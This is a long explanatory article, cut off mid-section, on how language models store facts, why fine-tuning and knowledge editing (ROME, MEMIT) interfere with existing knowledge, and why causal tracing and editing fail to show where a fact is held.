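# How New Information Changes What a Language Model Already Stores, and Why the Change Is Hard to Trace

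## How a language model holds facts, and what tracing one would mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every possible next word, and a well-trained model puts most of that probability on "Paris". The model learned this fact during training, when an automatic procedure adjusted billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's predictions fitted a very large body of text. Information stored in the weights, and therefore available even when the prompt does not contain it, is called parametric memory. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, includes facts, common sense and learned associations in parametric memory.

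A language model stores many facts in the same weights, so training it on one fact can change how it recalls another, and nothing records that this happened. Engineers face this problem whenever they update a model, as do researchers when they try to find where a model stores a fact or which training text led to an answer.

### From a prompt to "Paris"

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that is often several thousand numbers long. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate self-attention layers with two-layer feedforward blocks, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes.

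Attention moves information between token positions. The attention layer computes a query vector at the last position of the prompt, the word "is", and a key vector and a value vector at every position. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one similarity score per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the layer outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by those fractions. This lets the vector at "is" take in content from "capital" and "France". The feedforward block, or MLP layer, treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

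Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector at each position, so each position carries a running sum, called the residual stream. Normalization steps rescale this vector. One common version divides it by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries. The vector's direction then matters much more than its length, and adding a large component shrinks the share of everything else in the vector. A final matrix turns the vector at "is" into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

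Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from prompt to answer, and they are specific to each input. The weights (the embeddings and all the matrices) are the same for every input. If a user writes "Suppose France has moved its capital to Lyon" before asking the question, that context changes the activations and perhaps the answer, but not the weights. The weights usually also stay the same when a chat assistant seems to remember its user. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that the assistant Claude keeps notes about its user in a separate database and that its weights do not change after release.

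### What one training step does

Training compares a prediction with the text that actually follows. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.69; at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for every weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small distance against it:

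$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The step raises the output score of "Paris" in proportion to the 0.5 by which its probability falls short of 1, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. But to do this, it has to change matrices throughout the model that also process other sentences.

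Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on an already trained model, usually with a much narrower set of texts. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that requires less computation, leaves an original matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a correction to it, the product $BA$ of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers independently, while LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536. Transformer compares LoRA to putting a sticky note on a cookbook, with the original knowledge preserved underneath. Although $W$ is preserved, the model's answers can still change because every input goes through $W + BA$ while the correction is in use.

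### A memory with two weights

A linear associative memory is simple enough to show how teaching one fact disturbs another. An associative memory returns a stored value when it receives the matching key. In the linear kind, the whole memory is a matrix $W$, and multiplying it by a key $k$ gives the value $Wk$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats the final matrix of an MLP layer as such a memory and traces the idea to 1972 papers by Kohonen and by Anderson. For the capital of France, the key would be the activations produced by a prompt about it, and the value would be a vector that favours "Paris" at the output. (The keys and values inside attention are different vectors.) *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) extends this view to every weight matrix between the embeddings and the output scores.

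A standard way to write into such a memory is the delta rule, which *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) credits in its original form to Widrow and Hoff in 1960:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top$$

The rule subtracts what the memory currently returns for the key from the desired value $v$, multiplies this error by the key and a step size $\beta$, and adds the result to the memory. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) points out that this is exactly one gradient step on the squared error, so the rule is ordinary gradient descent in a single-layer model.

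Suppose each key has two entries and each value has one, so that $W$ is a pair of weights. The key (1, 0) stands for "capital of France" and the value 1 for "Paris". Storing this pair in an empty memory sets the weights to (1, 0), and the key then returns 1. Now suppose a new country is founded and we store its capital, with key (0.6, 0.8) and value −1. Before this write, the memory returns 0.6 for the new key, because the key partly resembles the French one. The error is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. With a step size of 1, the write adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (−0.96, −1.28), and the weights become (0.04, −1.28). The new key now returns −1, but the French key returns 0.04 instead of 1.

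| Lessons | Weights | Recall for France (target 1) | Recall for the new state (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| France, then the new state | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| The new state, then France | (1, −0.8) | 1 | −0.04 |
| Both by turns, many rounds | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The loss of 0.96 is the error, 1.6, times 0.6, the overlap of the two keys, which is calculated by multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the results. The same rule holds for any pair of keys. If the new state's key had been (0, 1), with no overlap, the weights would have ended at (1, −1) and France would still return 1. With the original keys, smaller steps would not have prevented the loss, because every step on the new lesson moves the weights along the same line, and training until the new answer is right ends at the same place. Returning to the old lesson does help. When the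 two lessons alternate, the damage to France shrinks in each round to 36% of what it was, and the weights settle at (1, −2), which gets both answers right. The memory therefore had room for both facts, and it lost the French one because of the order in which they were taught.

Correcting the error also makes the loss to France larger than it would be under a simpler rule, which adds the value times the key without checking what the memory already returns. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) notes a weakness in the simpler rule, under which repeated or conflicting associations pile up without correcting an earlier one. In the example, that rule would leave France at 0.4, but the new state would come back as −0.4 instead of −1.

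The same arithmetic applies to LoRA. In this example, LoRA would freeze the weights at (1, 0) and store the trained correction, (−0.96, −1.28), separately. Looking up France returns 0.04 with the correction on and 1 with it off. The frozen weights still hold the old fact, but the model can't retrieve it while the correction is on.

Real networks have many layers and nonlinear functions, but a version of "error times overlap" survives in them. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example shifts a model's predictions on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes out their result for one small step, where $x$ is the training example with answer $y$, and $x'$ is some other prompt:

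$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x') \; \mathcal{K}(x', x) \; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between prediction and target on the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ replaces key overlap and measures how much the outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for softmax, under which one token can gain probability only if others lose it. For the two-weight memory, with no softmax and a learning rate of 1, the formula gives −(0.6 × 1.6) = −0.96, as before. $\mathcal{K}$ is hard to obtain in practice because it requires gradients for both prompts, not just a weight matrix, and it can change during training. In this form the equation covers only the first token of an answer.

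The linear example also overstates the harm in one respect. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer as a stack of associative memories in which a function $\sigma$ decides how strongly each stored value responds to a partly matching key. A sharper $\sigma$ suppresses weak matches, which removes some of the interference, though transformer keys are dense and do overlap. The paper contrasts this with a memory designed by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. Each entry in that memory is one written fact whose key has about seven non-zero numbers out of 3,368, and a hard selection step discards any remaining overlap. A fact can therefore be traced by looking up its entry. But the computation needed to answer a question grows with the number of facts, whereas in a trained transformer it is fixed by the width of the layers.

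### Why overlap is normal

Some keys overlap because their meanings are related. "Capital of France" and "capital of Germany" have something in common, and a model that represents it can handle a question about a third country more easily. Keys for unrelated things also overlap, and the usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that corresponds to a direction in activation space. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so if the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines interference as what happens when a readout along one feature's direction also picks up other features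 that are active on the same input.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours stored in two dimensions. When the three directions are spread evenly around a circle, each pair is 120 degrees apart and has an overlap of −0.5, so pure red also registers as minus one half of green. How much this interference matters depends on how often the colours occur together and on how they are decoded. In the survey's smallest example, two features share a single dimension. If each is rarely active, a nonlinear decoder using ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained.

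The evidence for superposition is clearest in networks small enough to check. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in simple ReLU networks but added that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The features in a trained language model are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues stress, and researchers have to estimate them. A claim that two particular facts interfere because of superposition is therefore nearly always an inference.

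A single write has little effect on any one unrelated fact, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of only about 1/64. But fine-tuning makes thousands of writes, and the keys of real facts are far from random. Where those keys share a component, the small effects of the writes can all go in the same direction and add up.

Experiments on small neural networks showed how severely new training can damage earlier learning well before language models existed. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new ones, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth.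 In the first rounds, accuracy fell even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference, though catastrophic forgetting is now the more common term. People who learn one word list after another also forget part of the earlier list, but gradually.

French attributed forgetting mostly to overlapping internal representations, and much of the early work on remedies tried to separate them, for instance by keeping only a few units active for each item. This reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at generalizing to new examples. He also reports a result that is more encouraging for language models. In a domain with a lot of regular structure, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer showed catastrophic interference when it learned new items. A pretrained language model is in a roughly similar position,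 so new training may not always cause the collapse seen in 1989, though it may still be a mistake to assume that a large model is safe from it.

### Four questions in one word

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents, and afterwards the model no longer completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Someone who asks the engineers to trace the fact could want to know which part of the model holds it, what the fine-tuning changed, whether the fact is gone or still stored but not retrieved, or which document caused the new answer. Each question needs a different experiment, and the engineers can't answer any of them just by printing every weight from before and after the fine-tuning.

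Finding where a model holds a fact is called localization. In the two-weight memory that ended at (1, −2), the first weight contributes to both answers, and no part of it can be assigned to France. For language models, researchers don't even agree on which kind of component to search. Jia and colleagues describe one hypothesis that places knowledge in the feedforward layers, another that places it mainly in attention, and work on circuits that run through both. Researchers test these ideas by switching a component off (ablation) or copying activations from one run of the model into another (activation patching), then checking how the answer changes. These tests can show that the answer depends on a component, but not whether the component holds the fact or passes on something held elsewhere.

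Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the exact change an update made to the weights. In the example, the difference is (−0.96, −1.28). To find out what that did to the fact about France, we multiply the difference by the French key, and for any other fact we need that fact's key too. But a language model doesn't come with a list of its facts or their keys. In practice, people test the facts they think of, and damage to the others goes unnoticed until someone happens to ask about them.

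A fact is hidden if it is still in the weights but does not reach the output, and erased if nobody can recover it from the weights. A wrong answer is compatible with either, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that accuracy at a single moment of training cannot distinguish them. What a model outputs can differ widely from what it stores. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that transformers fine-tuned on part of an artificial grammar soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output but kept using them for much longer to interpret their input.

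Whether a fact counts as hidden or erased also depends on what the person trying to recover it can assume. In the example with weights (0.04, −1.28), the lesson about the new state changed the weights only along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 0.8. Someone who knows both keys, and knows that the memory held only France before that lesson, can work out that the old value was 1, so the fact is hidden. If the memory may also have held a third item with an unknown key, the deduction fails, and France is erased as far as this person can tell. Language models always hold unknown items. A successful recovery therefore shows that a fact was hidden, but a failed one does not show that it was erased, since another method or more outside knowledge might recover it.

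French describes an early test in which Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained a network on items it had lost and measured how long relearning took, a "savings" measure borrowed from the psychologist Ebbinghaus. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned very quickly, though later work found cases in which they did not. The measure needs a comparison with new items of the same kind, because a network that learns everything fast would otherwise appear to have retained the lost ones.

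Tracing can also mean estimating how much each training text contributed to an output, which is called training data attribution. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) places its one-step analysis alongside the best-known method of this type, the influence functions of Koh and Liang, which trace a prediction back to the training examples that shaped it. Even in the toy memory, "contributed" is ambiguous. After both lessons, the French key brings back 0.04. Adding up the writes gives the French lesson a contribution of 1 and the later lesson a contribution of −0.96. If we instead retrain without the French lesson, the later lesson starts from an error of −1, the weights end at (−0.6, −0.8), and the French key brings back −0.6. By this measure the French lesson contributed 0.64, the difference between 0.04 and −0.6. Both are reasonable definitions of a contribution, and they differ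 because the size of the later write depended on what was already in the memory.

Either calculation requires a record of the lessons, and the weights do not contain one. Storing 0.04 under the key (1, 0) and −1.28 under (0, 1), two items that do not affect each other, would produce the same weights, (0.04, −1.28).

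## Rewriting one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained model while leaving everything else as it was. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes a new key and value into one of the model's MLP matrices. The matrix was chosen using causal tracing, a procedure the paper introduced to find the part of the model that recalls facts. Edits at the location it picked out worked, which seemed to confirm that the model stored its facts there. Later experiments have undermined that conclusion, and some suggest that the old fact remains in the model after the edit.

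### Tracing a fact in three runs

Causal tracing runs a model three times on one prompt, for instance "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the building. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), it cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

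The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that at a chosen layer and token position the researchers put back the activations they saved from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, those activations carry information about the answer. The recovered probability is the indirect effect of that position and layer:

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

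Repeating the restored run for every layer and position gives a map of where the information travels. For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. States at the end of the prompt in the final layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. One MLP layer contributes little on its own, so researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which blurs the map.

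The ROME paper then repeated the restorations with the MLP outputs at the subject's last token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a low layer no longer helped, while restoring a higher one worked almost as well as before. The MLP computations in between therefore matter for recall. From this, the paper hypothesized that middle MLP layers take in the name of a subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. It also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could equally well store any fact.

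Later work has found facts in the same general region of newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced facts to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

### The rank-one edit

ROME edits the second matrix of one middle MLP layer, $W$. It needs a key for the subject and a value for the new answer. The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over a set of short random texts that end with the name. To find the value $v_*$, ROME searches by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the Space Needle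 stays a building. The weights do not change during the search. Only then does ROME write the pair into the matrix:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the error, as in the delta rule. $C$, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, summarizes which directions keys usually occupy. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the formula would be a delta-rule write with the step size that removes the whole error. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns the write away from directions that keys often occupy in ordinary text.

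The two-weight memory shows why this helps. Teaching it the capital of a new country cut the recall for France from 1 to 0.04. Suppose sampled keys have a mean square 100 times larger along the French key, (1, 0), than along (0, 1), with no correlation between the two. ROME's formula then gives the weights (0.985, −1.989), so the new country still returns −1 and France returns 0.985. The protection depends on the sample, so a fact whose key lies in a direction that Wikipedia text seldom uses gets very little of it.

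The denominator can also cause an edit to fail. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reproduced a known failure by editing a model to place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with the single token "China". The size of the update and the denominator were about three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges, and the model's perplexity rose fiftyfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A value of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A corrected version of ROME avoids this failure.

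To test editing, the ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and with questions about similar subjects that an edit should not affect. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in practically all cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was just as effective on the edited statement, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

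### From one fact to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeated writes damage the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that its performance in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, began to degrade at 32 edits. Their own method, MEMIT, calculates one update for a whole batch:

$$\Delta = R K^\top (C_0 + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

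The columns of $K$ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of $R$ are the errors the matrix currently makes on them, and $C_0$ is a scaled-up version of $C$ that stands in for the old facts. ROME makes the matrix return exactly the new value for the new key, whereas MEMIT allows small errors on new facts if this helps preserve the old ones.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change that the new facts need at layer 8. MEMIT then runs the model again, because later activations have shifted, and has layer 4 supply a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases and 88.6% of paraphrases, compared with about 50% on both measures for ROME. But for similar subjects, the share of cases in which the correct answer was more likely fell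 from 83.5% to 73.7%.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that this kind of damage kept accumulating when MEMIT made edits one after another. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the newer editors AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced such side effects. ROME and MEMIT are now mostly of historical interest as editors, but much of the evidence about what an edit does inside a model comes from them.

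### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

The ROME paper used editing to check its tracing results. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had found strong effects, and the paper concluded that its account of where a model stores facts was accurate. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) still describes this kind of editing as finding the layer and the key-value pair that encode a fact and then overwriting the value.

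The argument has two steps. First, restoring activations at a certain layer brings the answer back, so the weights there must produce the fact. Second, changing those weights changes the answer, so they must have stored the fact.

Inferring from activations which weights store a fact is uncertain, since earlier layers may have put the answer into the restored state. The freezing test shows that middle MLP layers are involved, but it can't distinguish a layer that stores the fact from one that converts information into a form later layers can use. Benz and colleagues found a possible sign that the answer was present earlier. They used the logit lens, which multiplies intermediate vectors by the model's output matrix to show which words score highest at each layer. For one prompt about the Space Needle, tracing pointed to layer 18, but "Seattle" was among the ten highest-scoring words at layer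 3. They suspected that the word "downtown" in the prompt was responsible, since the early signal disappeared when the prompt was reworded.

Rewording a prompt also changes which layer a fact is traced to. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Someone who wanted to edit a single layer would therefore get a different recommendation from each prompt. For the Space Needle, one rewording moved the trace from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, and tracing uses random noise, so it would take repeated runs of each prompt to tell how much of the movement comes from the wording. The traces did stay in roughly the same part of the model.

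Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing on a larger scale. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to write a false answer at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. Facts with a stronger trace at a layer were generally not easier to edit there, as they should have been if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

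One reason for the tiny gain is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrases or damage to similar subjects, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact rather than replace it. Across all these tasks and several editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. Tracing was most useful when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses, but even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

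This result is compatible with ROME's own comparison of layers. Averaged over many facts, middle layers are good places to edit, whether or not a particular fact's trace points to them. Park and Jo likewise found that the best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, and they chose their layers by testing them. ROME's edits succeed at almost any layer, which is a problem for the original argument because a successful edit is then little evidence of where the old fact was. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. This is close to what the ROME paper had conjectured about the middle layers. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the new fact, but not whether it held the old one.

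*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extends the case against using successful edits as evidence of where a model stores information, testing truthfulness instead of single facts. An earlier method had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (parallel units within the attention layers) in the model Alpaca-7B because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch found that the chosen heads stood out only because this edit was weak. When they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning all the heads together. They then edited 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that single head matched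 fine-tuning all the heads.

A model could store a single fact in a much narrower place than a broad tendency like truthfulness. Even so, the result for truthfulness has the same form as the one Hase and colleagues obtained for facts. According to Wang and Veitch, the strongest standard for localization requires showing that a location is unique, or at least necessary, for the behaviour.

### One mask that reverses many edits

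If an edit can succeed at a layer that did not hold the old fact, the old fact may survive the edit. Benz and colleagues found a hint of this when they changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. In the unedited model, words related to South Africa first appeared among the top ten at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24, so the model evidently processed the new birthplace differently from the old one. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this is because an edit concentrates a fact in one layer, while pretraining spreads it over many. This might also explain why edited facts are more likely than facts learned in pretraining to disappear under ordinary fine-tuning.

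*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding text to the prompt can make edited models return to their old answers. With a Wikipedia summary of the old answer at the start of the prompt, an edited LLaMA-3-8B gave that answer in about 55% of cases after ROME edits and about 73% after AlphaEdit edits. However, all the added texts contained the old answer, so the model may have copied it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced the return of the old answer to attention in later layers, but copying from the prompt would look the same.

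Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, changed the edited matrix rather than the prompt. Their mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the matrix. A one keeps the weight in that position, and a zero sets it to 0 rather than to its value before the edit. They trained a single mask on many different edits. If each edit depended on its own set of weights, such a mask would fail on edits that were not used in training.

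The mask was trained to make the old answer more probable than the new one by a clear margin, to remove at most 10% of the matrix, and to keep the masked model's output probabilities close to those of the unedited model.

For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained the mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits, each in its own copy of the model, and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts into the model at once, trained the mask on only the last of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 different edits. An edit counts as reversed when the old answer becomes more probable than the new one. Before masking, the old answer was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually in almost none.

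| Editor | Model | Weights removed from the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 10.0% | 82% | 17.80, 44.51, 25.68 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 9.46, 9.59, 10.14 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 7.43, 8.07, 7.76 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 4.5% | 74% | 17.80, 17.90, 19.00 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 9.46, 10.78, 12.53 |
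| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 7.43, 7.66, 7.74 |

In 60 to 78% of the unseen cases, the masked model's top answer also matched the original model's. This is a stricter test than reversal, which only requires the old answer to rank above one particular alternative.

Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing and allowed ROME to adjust for it. Editing success fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights to succeed, though more than a third succeeded without them. When applied after editing, the mask reverses 68 to 82% of unseen ROME edits, so roughly 18 to 32% would probably have survived without any adjustment, and ROME apparently had only a few ways around the mask.

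### Did the mask supply the old answers?

Training optimized the mask to produce the old answers, so those answers might have come from the mask rather than the model. Choosing which weights to remove is a form of training. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million entries, so a mask over it could encode a lot of information.

The mask never trained on the test facts, so it can't have memorized their answers, but it could have learned to favour common answers for each relation. That would work fairly well, because the training and test facts came from the same ten relations and had only 236 and 204 different true answers, respectively. On ten relations absent from training, the mask for ROME still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL, but only 59% in LLaMA-3.2, 20 points lower than on the relations it trained on. Some of its success in LLaMA-3.2 may therefore depend on favouring common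 answers.

The best evidence that the model supplied the answers comes from a comparison that involved no training. Holmov and colleagues set to zero the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most. This rule uses no information about any answer, and it reversed over 90% of edits in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. Removing the largest weights in the edited matrix also worked, but it required removing about 40% of the matrix's weights in GPT-2 XL and 50% in LLaMA-3.2. Many of the edits therefore hid the old fact without erasing it. The preference for the old answer survived the loss of almost half the matrix that ROME had edited, so it probably did not depend much on that matrix in the first place.

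It is less clear whether all edits share one mechanism. The model originally gave CounterFact's false answers a low probability, so almost anything that disables an edit will tend to make the old answer more likely than the false one again. Holmov and colleagues do not compare their mask with a random one of the same size, or apply it to an unedited model to see which answers change. Somewhat surprisingly, only 18% of the weights the mask removes are among those that ROME had changed strongly, and on average the edits had altered the masked weights much less than the rest. The mask may work by blocking a route out of the layer that any strong signal would use, including signals unrelated to editing.

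The perplexity figures are consistent with this suspicion. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL or Qwen2.5, the mask repaired part of the edit's damage. In the other four cases, it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text than the edit alone had. With MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2's perplexity was 32% above its original value after masking, even though the mask touched only one of the edited layers. So the mask does not restore the original model, and it removes weights that the model was using for other things. Because perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, we also can't use it to identify which other facts suffered.

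### Overattention as an explanation

Holmov and colleagues think that an edit hides the old fact by causing what they call overattention. They used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to the score of an answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited added 4.55 to the score of the new answer, about 35 times the 0.13 that the same layer added for the original answer in the unedited model. Later attention layers then contributed far more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the extra contribution appeared mainly at layers 19 to 21. Contributions from later MLP layers followed roughly the same pattern as before the edit. On this account, the edit writes such a strong signal at the subject's position that later attention layers carry it to the end of the prompt, where it outweighs the old fact that other parts of the model still provide. The mask removes the extra attention contribution,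 and the old answer returns.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the edit had replaced the old fact, because ROME writes at the last token of the subject, the model predicts at the end of the prompt, and only attention can move information from one to the other. Attention's contribution can also grow because the value vectors change, even if the attention weights stay the same. As Holmov and colleagues describe it, *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) provides separate evidence that the attention weights do change. It found excessive attention scores on edited subjects and treated them as a cause of damage to other facts. Normalization could also explain the suppression, since it would shrink whatever remains of the old fact if the edit signal at the same position were very large. The experiments so far provide stronger support for the claim that edits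 suppress old facts than for any one account of how they do so.

### Facts that should have changed too

If an edit changes a model's answer for the capital of France from Paris to Lyon, a consistent model would also change its answer about which city the French president works in. Edits mostly fail to change related answers in this way. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two test sets, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, built to measure whether an edit reaches related facts. *ALOE* (2026) still lists this failure among the known problems of current editors, along with unwanted changes to other facts about the same subject.

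Holmov and colleagues attribute this failure to suppression. An edit that only hides the old answer for one kind of prompt leaves the old fact available when the model reaches it another way. This is plausible, but one would expect the same failure even from an edit that erased its target completely. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and each needs its own edit. If the model holds related facts as separate associations, replacing one will not update the others. Telling the two explanations apart would require showing that the model uses the original fact to answer a related question, then checking whether it still does so after the edit.

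The same doubt applies to unlearning, the attempt to remove unwanted knowledge, such as private or dangerous information, from a model. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six methods and recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge just by telling the model which words in the question to focus on. More aggressive removal tended to damage the model's general abilities.

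## The same fact asked in several ways

A database holds one record for the capital of France, so correcting that record changes the answer to every query that reads it. If a language model stored facts this way, an edit that changed its answer to "What is the capital of France?" would also change its answer to a multiple-choice question about the same fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether models work this way and concluded that they encode facts separately for different question formats. Their experiments give good evidence that the parts a model depends on for an answer vary with the format. The evidence that the model stores the fact several times is weaker, because one stored fact with a separate route to it for each format could produce much the same results.

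### Does a fact appear in every format at once?

The study used five kinds of fact: a country's capital, its official language, the country a landmark is in, the city of a company's headquarters, and the instrument a musician plays. It tested the model on each fact in six formats. The model had to continue a sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose among four answers, identify the wrong answer of two, or judge whether a statement was true.

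If every format reads the same store, a model that has learned a fact well enough to give it in one format should also give it in any other format it can handle. Elhelo and colleagues write this as a prediction about the order of events in training:

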